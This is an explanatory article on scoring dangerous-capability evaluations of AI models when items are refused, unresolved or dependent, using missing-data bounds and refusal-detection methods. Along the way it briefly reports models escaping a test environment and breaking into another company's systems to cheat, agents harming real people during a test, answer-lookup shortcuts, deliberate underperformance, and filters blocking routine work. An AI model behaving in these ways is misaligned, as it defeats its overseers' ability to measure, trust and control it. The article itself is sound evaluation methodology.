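# How dangerous-capability evaluations should report refused, unresolved or dependent test items

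## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure, and which items spoil the count?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person cause serious harm, or cause it on its own. The harms that evaluators study most closely include cyberattacks and the making of chemical or biological weapons. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and many publish the results in a "model report" or "system card". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these results, traces the practice to the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

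A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, separates this from alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. The primer defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real barrier on a credible path to harm, so an evaluator has to start from an actor and a barrier. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with at most undergraduate science training and about $15,000 to spend, whose main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill. Troubleshooting questions about laboratory work suit that case because a model that answers them as a specialist would lowers that obstacle.

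Evaluators use several kinds of test. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model and judge how useful it is. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its result is usually the fraction the model gets right. Items without a clean result are a problem in all of these tests, but in a benchmark they change the fraction itself.

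Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a common division of labour. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, used virology tests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped build, and had METR, an independent group that tests AI models, examine how far the model could automate AI research. Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates, with error bars, for turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

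Outside evaluators depend on the developers' consent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models at all. Other outsiders work from the published evidence alone, as MCNAIR did when it reviewed Anthropic's judgement on biological and chemical weapons. They can only know how many test items went unanswered if the developer publishes the number.

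### From a count to a verdict

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, and a run is one attempt by the model at one item. (Usage varies: McCaslin and colleagues use "run" for a pass through the whole test.) In the simplest case the evaluator marks each item right or wrong and divides:

score = number of items correct ÷ denominator

The denominator is the number of items the evaluator divides the successes by. It is fixed as long as every item yields a result, but if some items do not, the evaluator has to choose it. When the model attempts each item several times, the evaluator must first combine the attempts into one result per item by averaging them, taking the majority result, or counting the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (government bodies in nine countries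 and the European Union), warns that these methods measure different things.

An evaluator reaches a verdict by comparing a score with a danger threshold, the score or finding at which the evaluator treats a capability as present and further precautions as due. On its long virology tasks, Anthropic regards an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold is the average score of human experts, 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On a test of designing DNA fragments, the lower of two levels of concern requires the model to satisfy five criteria for all ten target pathogens by at least one method, and the model met all five for one pathogen. The 0.81 exceeds its threshold by only 0.01, so a different decision about a few doubtful items could move it across, whereas the 0.58 is far above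 its threshold.

To "rule in" a capability is to conclude with high confidence that the model has it at a level of concern, and to "rule out" a capability is to conclude with high confidence that the model lacks it. A test may support only one of these conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary laboratory test in which a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has it, and a reason for further testing. The questions are multiple-choice and easier than real bench work, so a model that fails them probably lacks the skill, but a model that passes may lack it too. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that evaluators fix such ranges before running the test, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

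How often a test can rule out a dangerous capability is disputed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to do so. The specimen entry gives a more optimistic view, but its reasoning assumes that the test is easier than the harmful task and that the model made a real effort on the test. A refusal breaks the second assumption, because a model that never attempted an easy question has not failed it.

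Developers also act when the evidence supports neither verdict. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability for its forthcoming model Astra. That level is defined in words, without a score. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its internal security once it judged that the model might reach the level. By the model's release in September, OpenAI had ruled the capability in. Anthropic took a similar approach to a lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1 (significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons). It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its model passes the threshold, but applies the protections anyway.

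Errors in the score do different damage depending on their direction. If a test understates the capability, a developer may release the model without the precautions it calls for. This is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer often cannot reverse the release, as McCaslin and colleagues note. If a test overstates the capability, the developer restricts people for no gain in safety. Restriction has drawbacks even when there is good reason for it. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity and accepts that its filters will block some benign uses, and CSIS argues that defenders need capable models before attackers have them. To act on an uncertain score, an evaluator therefore also needs to know the likely direction of the error.

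### Underlying capability and deployed behaviour

A score can measure either underlying capability or deployed behaviour. Underlying capability is what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. Deployed behaviour is what a user gets from the released system with its safeguards against misuse turned on. These safeguards can be model-level, where the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, or system-level, such as a filter that inspects the exchange and can block it.

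Two Anthropic models illustrate the difference. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but have different safeguards. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1, which has the full safeguards, to learn what the public will experience, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones, to measure the underlying capabilities. The separation was incomplete because Mythos 5.1 was still prone to "refusal-based underperformance" on several biological tests. Anthropic took some of those scores from an earlier version of the model without the safeguards.

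What a refusal means depends on what the evaluation measures. OpenAI tested Astra with adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and scored it by the share of attacks it successfully refused, so each refusal counted as a success. (OpenAI left its production filters out of this test, so the score covers only the model-level part of deployed behaviour.) In a test of underlying capability, a refusal of the same prompt would leave a gap in the data, because it wouldn't show whether the model could have answered.

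The distinction matters for security because the underlying capability becomes available to a malicious user who gets around the safeguards or to someone who steals the weights. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, warns that a developer can improve the public service's score by adding a filter without reducing what the underlying model can do. McCaslin and colleagues raise a similar concern about reports that give results only for models with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone defeats them. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before the test begins, and to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

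### Refused, unresolved and dependent items

A refused item is one on which the model declined to answer, or a filter blocked the answer. Suppose an item asks why a pin-tumbler lock opens only with the right key, and the model declines because it treats the question as a request for help with burglary. The evaluator learns nothing about the model's knowledge of locks. The number of items lost this way varies widely with the model and the setting. Across the twelve models in *FUSE*, the share of empty responses ranged from zero to 78.6%, and silent filtering by the companies that serve the models was a major source of confusion. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) has results for eight models on 20 cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.2 had a refusal rate of 62% in one setting. In another, most of the models hardly ever refused, but GPT-5.2 declined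 13% of the hard challenges.

An unresolved item ends without a valid grade for some reason other than refusal. For example, the connection might drop while the model is converting a cake recipe from cups to grams, or the model might finish and two graders might disagree over whether "about 240 grams" is close enough. An item is also unresolved if the model cheats. The International Network lists some of the shortcuts that models take, such as looking up a benchmark's answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in was fairly strong evidence of hacking skill, but a correct answer taken from a stolen solution is not evidence of the skill that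 the item tests.

Safety measures can produce unresolved items. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including real-time monitoring. If a monitor stops a run halfway, the item has no grade. Unresolved items can also be harder to tell apart from refused ones than the definitions suggest, because an empty reply may come from a filter or from a technical fault, and the two can look identical from the outside.

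Refused and unresolved items are both missing items when the aim is to measure underlying capability. Dependent items are a separate problem. They may all have valid grades, but their results tend to go together because they share a scenario, a source, a skill or an earlier step. For example, if ten questions are about a single railway timetable, a model may get all ten right or all ten wrong depending on whether it reads the Sunday column correctly, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The imaginary laboratory test of McCaslin and colleagues has 48 questions with an average of six steps each, or about 288 graded steps. These are not 288 separate pieces of evidence, because a model that has misunderstood a procedure is likely to miss several of its steps.

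Missing items can bias the score, because their true results could be mostly passes or mostly failures. Refusals may be especially likely to cause this bias, since safeguards target the requests closest to real harm, and the missing results may therefore be the ones the evaluator most needs. Dependence between items mainly affects precision. The score may be right on average, but it rests on less evidence than the number of items suggests, so an error bar calculated as if the items were independent will be too narrow.

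### An invented test of 100 items

All three problems appear in the following test, which is invented. Its figures describe no real model. The test has 100 items in 10 scenarios, with 10 items to a scenario, and the evaluator has set the danger threshold at 60% in advance. The results are these:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Correct | 45 |
| Wrong | 25 |
| Refused | 20 |
| Unresolved | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

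Seventy items have a clear grade. The threshold in this test concerns underlying capability, so the 20 refusals and 10 unresolved items are all missing results, and how the evaluator treats them can decide whether the reported score falls above or below 60%. If the test measured deployed behaviour instead, the refusals would count as results and only the 10 unresolved items would be missing. The items within each scenario are also related, so it is unclear how much independent evidence the 70 grades provide.

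## How does the score change when missing items are dropped, marked wrong or bounded?

In the invented test, the model answers 45 items correctly and 25 incorrectly, and 30 items are missing. To compute a single score, the evaluator has to assume something about how the model would have done on the missing 30. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into the scoring rule.

Let c be the number of correct items, w the number of wrong ones, m the number of missing ones and n the total. Let g be the share of the missing items that the model would have got right. The score on the whole test is then

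score = (c + g × m) ÷ n

which for the invented test is (45 + 30g) ÷ 100. The evaluator knows everything in this formula except g, and the common scoring rules differ only in the value they put in its place.

### The rules and their formulas

An evaluator who drops the missing items computes c ÷ (c + w), which is 45 ÷ 70 = 64.3%. The general formula gives the same result when g is 64.3%, so the evaluator is assuming that the model would have succeeded on the missing items at the same rate as on the ones it answered, or on about 19 of the 30.

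Marking the missing items wrong keeps all 100 items in the denominator and gives c ÷ n, or 45%. Here g is zero, so the evaluator assumes that the model could not have done any of the 30.

When missing multiple-choice items are marked wrong, a model that refuses every four-option question scores zero, while one that guesses blindly gets about a quarter right. Chance credit removes this difference by giving each missing item the expected score of a blind guess. With k options per question, the score is (c + m ÷ k) ÷ n. If the invented test has four options per question, the score is (45 + 7.5) ÷ 100 = 52.5%. This assumes that the model knows nothing useful about the missing items. Chance credit makes little sense for open-ended tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, where a blind guess almost never works.

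Worst-case bounds replace the single score with a range. The evaluator counts every missing item first as a failure and then as a success, which gives a range from c ÷ n to (c + m) ÷ n, or 45% to 75%. The range requires no assumption about g, because g is a share and must lie between zero and one.

| Rule | Assumed successes among the 30 missing items | Score | Against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
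| Drop | 19.3 | 64.3% | Above |
| Mark wrong | 0 | 45% | Below |
| Chance credit (four options) | 7.5 | 52.5% | Below |
| Worst-case bounds | 0 to 30 | 45% to 75% | Both sides |

The model gave the same 70 answers in every row. It reaches the threshold only if it would have solved at least 15 of the missing 30 items, since 45 + 15 = 60. An evaluator can also estimate each missing result separately, for instance with item response theory, which statistically models each item's difficulty and the test-taker's ability, but this also substitutes an assumption for g.

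### When are items missing at random?

Dropping missing items gives the right score on average if they are missing at random. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) defines this to mean that whether a result is observed is statistically independent of what the result is. A server fault that wiped out 30 of 100 results regardless of their content would satisfy the definition, as would running only 70 items, chosen at random, to save money. In both cases the 70 remaining items are a fair sample of the 100.

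The assumption is most credible when the process that made the data go missing is known to be random, as in these two examples. Otherwise it is hard to test. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Roderick Little, who accepts the assumption in many settings but concedes that the observed data usually cannot show whether it holds.

Refusals are unlikely to be random, because the filter or the model's training selects which items to refuse by how hazardous they appear. Economists face a similar problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. People tend to take a job only if it pays more than some personal minimum, so observed wages are higher than those that people without jobs would have earned. No amount of data on people in work corrects for this difference.

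Dropping refused items can bias the score in either direction, because hazardous questions are not necessarily difficult. Suppose a test for locksmiths includes questions about opening a bank vault, which the model refuses and which are also the hardest in the test. If it would have solved only 6 of the 30 missing items, its true score is 51%, and dropping them overstates it by 13 points. If the model instead refuses simple questions because they contain the word "burglar", it might have solved 27 of the 30. Its true score would then be 72%, and dropping them would understate it by 8 points. Another reason to expect understatement is that a model may need to understand a question quite well to recognise it as dangerous, in which case it would refuse mainly the questions it could answer.

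This argument depends on how safeguards work, and its strength will vary between tests. An evaluator can check part of it by comparing refusal rates on mild and hazardous items. Different rates would show that refusals are not spread evenly over the test, but not how the model would have done on the items it refused.

A milder version of the assumption holds only within groups of similar items. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the ten scenarios in the invented test are mild and five are hazardous:

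| Scenarios | Items | Answered | Correct | Success rate on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Hazardous | 50 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 45 | 64.3% |

If items are missing at random within each group, the evaluator should apply the 80% success rate to all 50 mild items and the 36% rate to all 50 hazardous ones. That gives 40 + 18 = 58 successes, or 58%, which is below the threshold. Dropping the missing items gives 64.3% because hazardous items make up half the test but only 25 of the 70 answers.

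Statisticians disagree about how far this kind of adjustment can go. Donald Rubin, who introduced the term "missing at random", argued that it becomes more believable that results are missing at random as researchers record more background information about each case. Charles Manski replied that there is no general reason to expect this, since results can be missing at random given a few characteristics but not given a longer list. Manski's caution seems right for refusals. Sorting by scenario removes the difference between mild and hazardous scenarios, but the safeguards may still trigger refusals on particular items within a hazardous scenario.

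### Where the worst-case bounds come from

The modern treatment of the bounds comes from econometrics, where Manski published the formal analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the bounds as a case of partial identification, in which the data and assumptions together limit a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value.

The derivation starts by splitting the score into the part that comes from answered items and the part that comes from missing ones:

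score = (success rate on answered items × share answered) + (success rate on missing items × share missing)

For the invented test this is 0.643 × 0.70 + g × 0.30, or 0.45 + 0.30g. Every number except g comes from the test results. Setting g to zero gives 45% and setting it to one gives 75%. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the items are missing, and its width equals the missing share on any test that scores items between zero and one.

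Manski separates this problem from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the evaluator writes another 9,900 items of the same kind and the model again leaves 30% of them without a result. The success rate on answered items becomes much more precise, but the bounds remain 30 points wide because the new items bring new gaps with them. (Sampling error comes on top of the bounds if the 100 items stand for a larger set of possible items.)

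An election poll shows how large the problem can get. Dominitz and Manski describe a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If responses are missing at random, the estimate of his support is 54.4%. Without any assumption about the non-respondents, it is anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not change that range. Only information or assumptions about the missing cases can narrow it. For a refused item, that information might come from a helpful-only model, if the evaluator can get one.

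### Narrowing the bounds with weaker assumptions

An evaluator can choose from many assumptions between "missing at random" and no assumption at all. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" describes the trade-off: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The evaluator therefore needs an assumption that is weak enough to defend but still strong enough to give a useful result.

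Sorting the missing items by cause is often the easiest approach to defend. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, studied a survey of HIV infection in rural Malawi. Some people's HIV status was missing because they had moved away, which was probably unrelated to infection. Others had refused the test or were in hospital, which might well be related. Jiang and Ding assumed that people whose results were missing for unrelated reasons resembled the whole population, and made no assumption about the rest. Their method cut the width of the bounds by more than half.

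In an evaluation, technical faults can be treated like the people who moved away. Suppose all ten unresolved items in the invented test came from a server failure that struck at random. Jiang and Ding's formula removes these ten from the denominator and bounds the 20 refusals as before. The range becomes 45 ÷ 90 to 65 ÷ 90, or 50% to 72.2%, which is about 22 points wide instead of 30 but still contains the threshold. The evaluator has to check that the cause is unrelated to the model's ability. A run that timed out would not qualify, since models probably run out of time more often on hard items. Where the cause is in doubt, Jiang and Ding suggest moving categories in and out of the random group and reporting how the bounds change.

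The evaluator may also know the direction of the bias without knowing its size. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023), in *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, consider medical and social data in which the outcome is more common among the missing cases than among the observed ones. This assumption raises the lower bound to the observed rate. In the invented test, the range becomes 64.3% to 75%, which is entirely above the threshold. If the evaluator instead assumes that the missing items are no easier for the model than the answered ones, the range becomes 45% to 64.3% and the verdict is undecided. Since the assumed direction can decide the result, and refusals could plausibly bias the score either way, the evaluator needs evidence for the assumption from the items themselves.

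Another option is to assume a limit on how far the model's success rate on missing items can differ from its rate on answered ones, which Dominitz and Manski call a bounded-variation assumption. If the limit is 20 points, the score in the invented test lies between 58.3% and 70.3%. If it is 10 points, the score lies between 61.3% and 67.3%, which is entirely above the threshold. The verdict changes when the success rate on missing items is 14.3 points below the rate on answered ones. Reporting this tipping point is useful even when nobody can defend a particular limit, because readers can judge whether a gap of that size is plausible. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters follow up some of the non-respondents to gather evidence for setting the limit. An evaluator could likewise obtain answers to a sample of the refused items.

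Combining several sets of bounds can also narrow them. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival rates lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true survival rate is the same for all three, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, doesn't affect this result because the other two already rule out everything it does. An evaluator could combine bounds from two wordings of a test in the same way if the wording affects how often the model refuses but not its capability. That condition is hard to meet, because a wording that reduces refusals may also make the questions easier to understand.

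### Three rules in published use

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They count refusals, unreadable answers, technical errors and missing outputs as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator. They argue that a model should not be able to raise its apparent accuracy by declining to answer difficult questions, and that a licensing examination measures correct answers, which a refusal does not provide.

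The rule suits the test in most of these cases. Medical examination questions give a model little reason to refuse on safety grounds, so a refusal probably reflects a lack of knowledge. Xun and colleagues checked this for one group of refusals. When they removed the images from questions that depended on them, OpenAI's GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer and explained that the figure was missing. They then made the models guess, and concluded that the refusals reflected uncertainty. The rule is harder to justify for technical errors, because a fault at the company serving a model can lose it marks for reasons unrelated to its medical knowledge.

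Xun and colleagues also excluded 93 questions from the same benchmark because the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn them or published no single usable answer. The questions themselves were at fault, so they were removed for every model, which keeps the comparison between models fair. They make up 0.7% of the original set, so even in the worst case they could change a score by less than one point.

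Dropping items does more harm when whether an item is dropped depends on the response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page presents data on whether disguised harmful requests got past the safeguards of six models. Another model, GPT-4, graded each reply. The data set scores a harmful reply as 1 and a refusal as 0, and leaves out replies whose verdict was unclear or empty. Scoring refusals as 0 suits a test of safeguards, but leaving out the unclear verdicts assumes that they would have split between harmful and harmless in the same proportion as the clear ones. That is doubtful, because a partly helpful reply is harder to grade than a flat refusal. The page describes the remaining table of results as 100% observed, so a reader who looks only at the table cannot tell how many replies are missing.

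*CyberSecEval 4* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI evaluations, counts refusals as a good result. The suite adapts a set of cybersecurity tests by Meta. One test asks for help with attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. A judge model classifies each response as malicious or benign, and the scoring program automatically classifies refusals as benign. The published "accuracy" is the share of benign responses.

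Two models reached the same accuracy in very different ways:

| Model | Malicious | Refused | Other benign | Accuracy | Malicious share of unrefused responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 65.2% | 61.5% |

As a measure of deployed behaviour, the equal scores are correct, because a user who sent these 23 prompts would have received malicious help eight times from either model. They would be misleading as a measure of underlying capability. GPT-5.4 answered everything, so its share of malicious responses is 34.8% with no gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left ten items open, and its share without refusals could be anywhere from 34.8% to 78.3%. (Inspect Evals ran only 23 of the test's 1,000 prompts and presents the figures mainly as a check that its software works, so they are no basis for ranking the models.)

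A companion test in the suite scores refusals the opposite way. It consists of harmless security questions that may look suspicious, and a refusal counts against the model. The two tests are consistent because both concern what a user gets from the model.

The published counts for GPT-5.1 also leave one of the 23 items unexplained. They list 5 malicious responses, 5 refusals and 12 other benign responses, which add up to 22. The accuracy of 73.9% equals 17 ÷ 23, so the calculation includes the missing item in the total but doesn't count it as benign. Evaluators can also mark items wrong by accident. In April 2026 Inspect Evals corrected three other tasks in which the scoring program had silently recorded a zero or a failure when it couldn't read the judge model's output. The error was most visible in a task on repairing flawed software, where it made models look less capable than they were.

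### Who gains when a model skips an item?

Examiners in schools and universities have long disagreed about whether to mark blank answers wrong. Those in favour argue that a candidate who knew the answer would have given it, and that candidates who could skip questions without penalty would answer only the ones they were sure of. But whether a candidate leaves a blank depends partly on temperament. A cautious candidate may skip questions she would have got right half the time, and so score lower than a bolder one who knows no more.

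Some tests have tried to keep a candidate's willingness to guess from affecting the score. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university entrance test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question and nothing for a blank. A blind guess had one chance in five of gaining a point and four chances in five of losing a quarter, so on average it scored the same as a blank. Chance credit also makes guessing and skipping equal, by giving a blank the average score of a blind guess. Examiners also distinguish questions a candidate skipped from questions she did not reach before time ran out, which resembles the difference between refused and unresolved items.

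All these arguments depend on the candidate wanting a high score. That is true in an ordinary benchmark, where developers compete for the top place, and dropping missing items would give them a reason to build models that abstain. In the invented test, a model that also refused ten of the items it got wrong would raise its score from 64.3% (45 ÷ 70) to 75% (45 ÷ 60) if missing items were dropped, but would stay at 45% if they were marked wrong. Xun and colleagues are right to remove that advantage in a medical examination.

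In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a low score spares it extra precautions. Suppose the model refuses ten of the items it would have answered correctly. If refusals are marked wrong, its score falls from 45% to 35%. Dropping them doesn't prevent the problem either, because the score still falls below the threshold, to 35 ÷ 60 = 58.3%. This can happen without anyone intending it, since training a model to refuse more dangerous requests is a normal safety measure.

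The upper bound, by contrast, stays at (35 + 40) ÷ 100 = 75% after the extra refusals in the same example. Turning a correct answer into a refusal moves one item from c to m and leaves their sum unchanged, while turning a wrong answer into a refusal raises the bound. A model can therefore lower its upper bound only by giving more wrong answers. This makes the upper bound sensible to use when the worry is that an evaluator will miss a dangerous capability. However, it can be far too high, because a weak model that refused every item would have an upper bound of 100%. A model can also still lower it by answering wrongly on purpose.

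### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The oldest objection to worst-case bounds is that the resulting errors are too large to be useful. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis in 1954 for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran had come to hold this objection. Jiang and Ding agree that the bounds often describe unrealistic extremes, in which every missing case turns out the same way. A model with a 64% success rate on answered items is unlikely to get all 30 missing ones right, or all 30 wrong.

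Manski answers that a wide range correctly reflects how little the data show. He argues that researchers who find the range too wide should accept a weaker conclusion rather than adopt an assumption just because it produces a single number. This is persuasive, but an evaluator still has to decide whether a model needs more precautions, and a range of 45% to 75% does not settle that.

The objection is more serious when more items are missing. For the model in *FUSE* with 78.6% empty responses, the bounds would be almost 79 points wide, too wide to be much use to an evaluator. When only a few items are missing, the bounds are often enough to establish whether the score is above or below a threshold. A model with 45 correct answers out of 100 is certain to be below a 60% threshold if fewer than 15 items are missing, whatever the reason.

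When the bounds do contain the threshold, they also show how much more work the evaluator needs to do. In the invented test, the evaluator could try to obtain valid results for the 30 missing items one at a time, and stop after 15 successes or 16 failures. With 15 more successes the score is at least 60%, and with 16 more failures it can be no higher than 59%.

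## How can an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability?

The worst-case bounds for the invented test count all 25 wrong answers as genuine errors, but some may be unrecognised refusals. If five are, the counts become 45 correct, 20 wrong and 35 missing. The upper bound rises from 75% to 80%, while the lower bound stays at 45%. An evaluator who drops missing items would then report 45 ÷ 65 = 69.2% instead of 64.3%.

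A low score can come from refusal or inability, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 32 models 631 requests to design toxic proteins, and used software to estimate whether each sequence was biologically plausible and toxic. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.0% because it refused every request. Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model, refused no requests but also scored 0.0%, because none of its sequences passed all the checks.

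### What refusals look like in the record

Refusals take at least five forms, and a scoring program that only looks for correct answers can mistake all of them for failures:

| Form of refusal | What the record contains | Likely grade if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open statement | A sentence declining the request | Wrong |
| Filter block | A standard notice, an error code or an empty reply | Wrong, or a technical fault |
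| Partial or vague answer | An answer with gaps, sometimes with a warning | Wrong or partly right |
| Agent that stops midway | Useful early steps, then evasion or nothing | Failed task |
| Deliberate underperformance | A wrong answer that looks ordinary | Wrong |

When a model openly declines a task, the refusal is easy to spot and may include a reason. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorts these reasons into 16 categories, which separate a model's claim that it should not do a task from a claim that it cannot. A claim that it cannot is weak evidence of inability, because a model trained to decline politely may say "I can't help with that" about something it could do easily.

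Partial answers are harder to classify. Suppose a model explains the pins and springs of a lock but leaves out how the key lifts them. The model may have withheld that part or been unable to give it. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, five times each, and found 29.1% direct refusals, 1.1% indirect refusals (where the model changed the subject or answered a narrower question) and 15.8% partial answers. Another 1.3% of responses were off-topic or cut short for reasons unrelated to safety. A published refusal rate is hard to interpret without its definition, since the rate here is 30.2% if it counts only direct and indirect refusals and 47.3% if it also counts partial and unusable responses.

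Agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, can also refuse partway. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 40 cybersecurity challenges where the scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped making progress halfway. The scoring program had recorded only that these agents did not submit the right answer.

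### How many refusals come from the filter?

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) separated refusals by the provider's filter from refusals by the model. Their benchmark, which the company LatchBio helped build, gives agents 107 biology tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research, often with vocabulary that could trigger a filter. The other 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. The researchers ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) three times each on every task, for a total of 5,136 runs.

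They presented the tasks in two ways. In the direct version the agent has to do the task, and in the other version it only has to judge whether an AI system should accept the task. The results for GPT-5.5 on routine tasks show how much this matters:

| What the agent had to do | Filter blocked | Model declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| Judge whether to accept it | 40% | 20% | 60% |

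The 60% figure, which LatchBio also highlights in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, comes from a single harness and from the version where the agent only judges the task. The filter produced two thirds of those refusals. In the direct version, where the agent had to do the work, the filter produced about nine in ten refusals. The direct version is the relevant one for a capability test, since a model that recommends rejecting a task might still carry it out when asked.

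Because the filter acts before the model, evaluators also can't see how the model would have handled the blocked tasks. The model's own refusals can appear only among the 60% of tasks that get through. GPT-5.5 declined 4% of all the routine tasks, or about 7% of those it received.

Wintermute and colleagues think that the filters react mainly to wording. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards, and combinations that refused many of one kind also refused many of the other (correlation 0.91). If they are right, an evaluator can learn almost nothing about ability from a filter block, because a word like "pathogen" triggered it. A refusal by the model itself can be slightly more informative. An agent that opens a data file, recognises a disguised toxin and then declines has shown some skill in biology, though not the skill the task was meant to test.

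Filter blocks are easy to count when the provider labels them. Wintermute and colleagues searched for a fixed sentence in replies from OpenAI and xAI, and for a field in Anthropic's replies that gives refusal as the reason for stopping. About 10% of runs produced no usable output, and the researchers counted these as not blocked when they computed refusal rates. If some of them were silent blocks, which have no label, the true refusal rates are higher.

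### Keywords, judge models and human readers

The simplest way to find refusals is to search the transcripts for phrases such as "sorry" or "not able". Dubois and colleagues found a few cases this way in their cybersecurity transcripts, but their manual review showed that models refused in varied language and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Phrase matching did fairly well in two tests on single responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a model trained to classify refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared phrase matching with a panel of judge models on 150 responses and found four disagreements, all of them hedged refusals that phrase matching had missed.

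A judge model reads the response, or the whole transcript, and assigns a label. It can recognise a refusal that contains no set phrase, and in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) a judge matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses. Judge models may err in the opposite direction from keyword matching, by labelling compliance as refusal. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a human reader checked 100 responses chosen to include many difficult cases. The two judge models agreed on 89 of them, and the human disagreed with their shared label on eight of those 89. In seven of the eight, the judges had labelled the response a refusal and the human considered it compliance. The sample was small and only one person checked it, so this tendency could be specific to those judges and their instructions.

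If a search misses a refusal, the item stays among the wrong answers and the upper bound is too low, which could hide a dangerous capability. A judge that mislabels a failed attempt as a refusal makes the safer mistake, because the upper bound is then too high. The judge could also mislabel a correct answer as a refusal, which would treat the item as missing and make the lower bound too low. An evaluator can prevent this by looking for refusals only among the items already graded wrong.

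Dubois and colleagues also report that some judge models started doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some described content that was not there. They recommend clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends, and making the judge cite the passage that supports its label. They also had their judge read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

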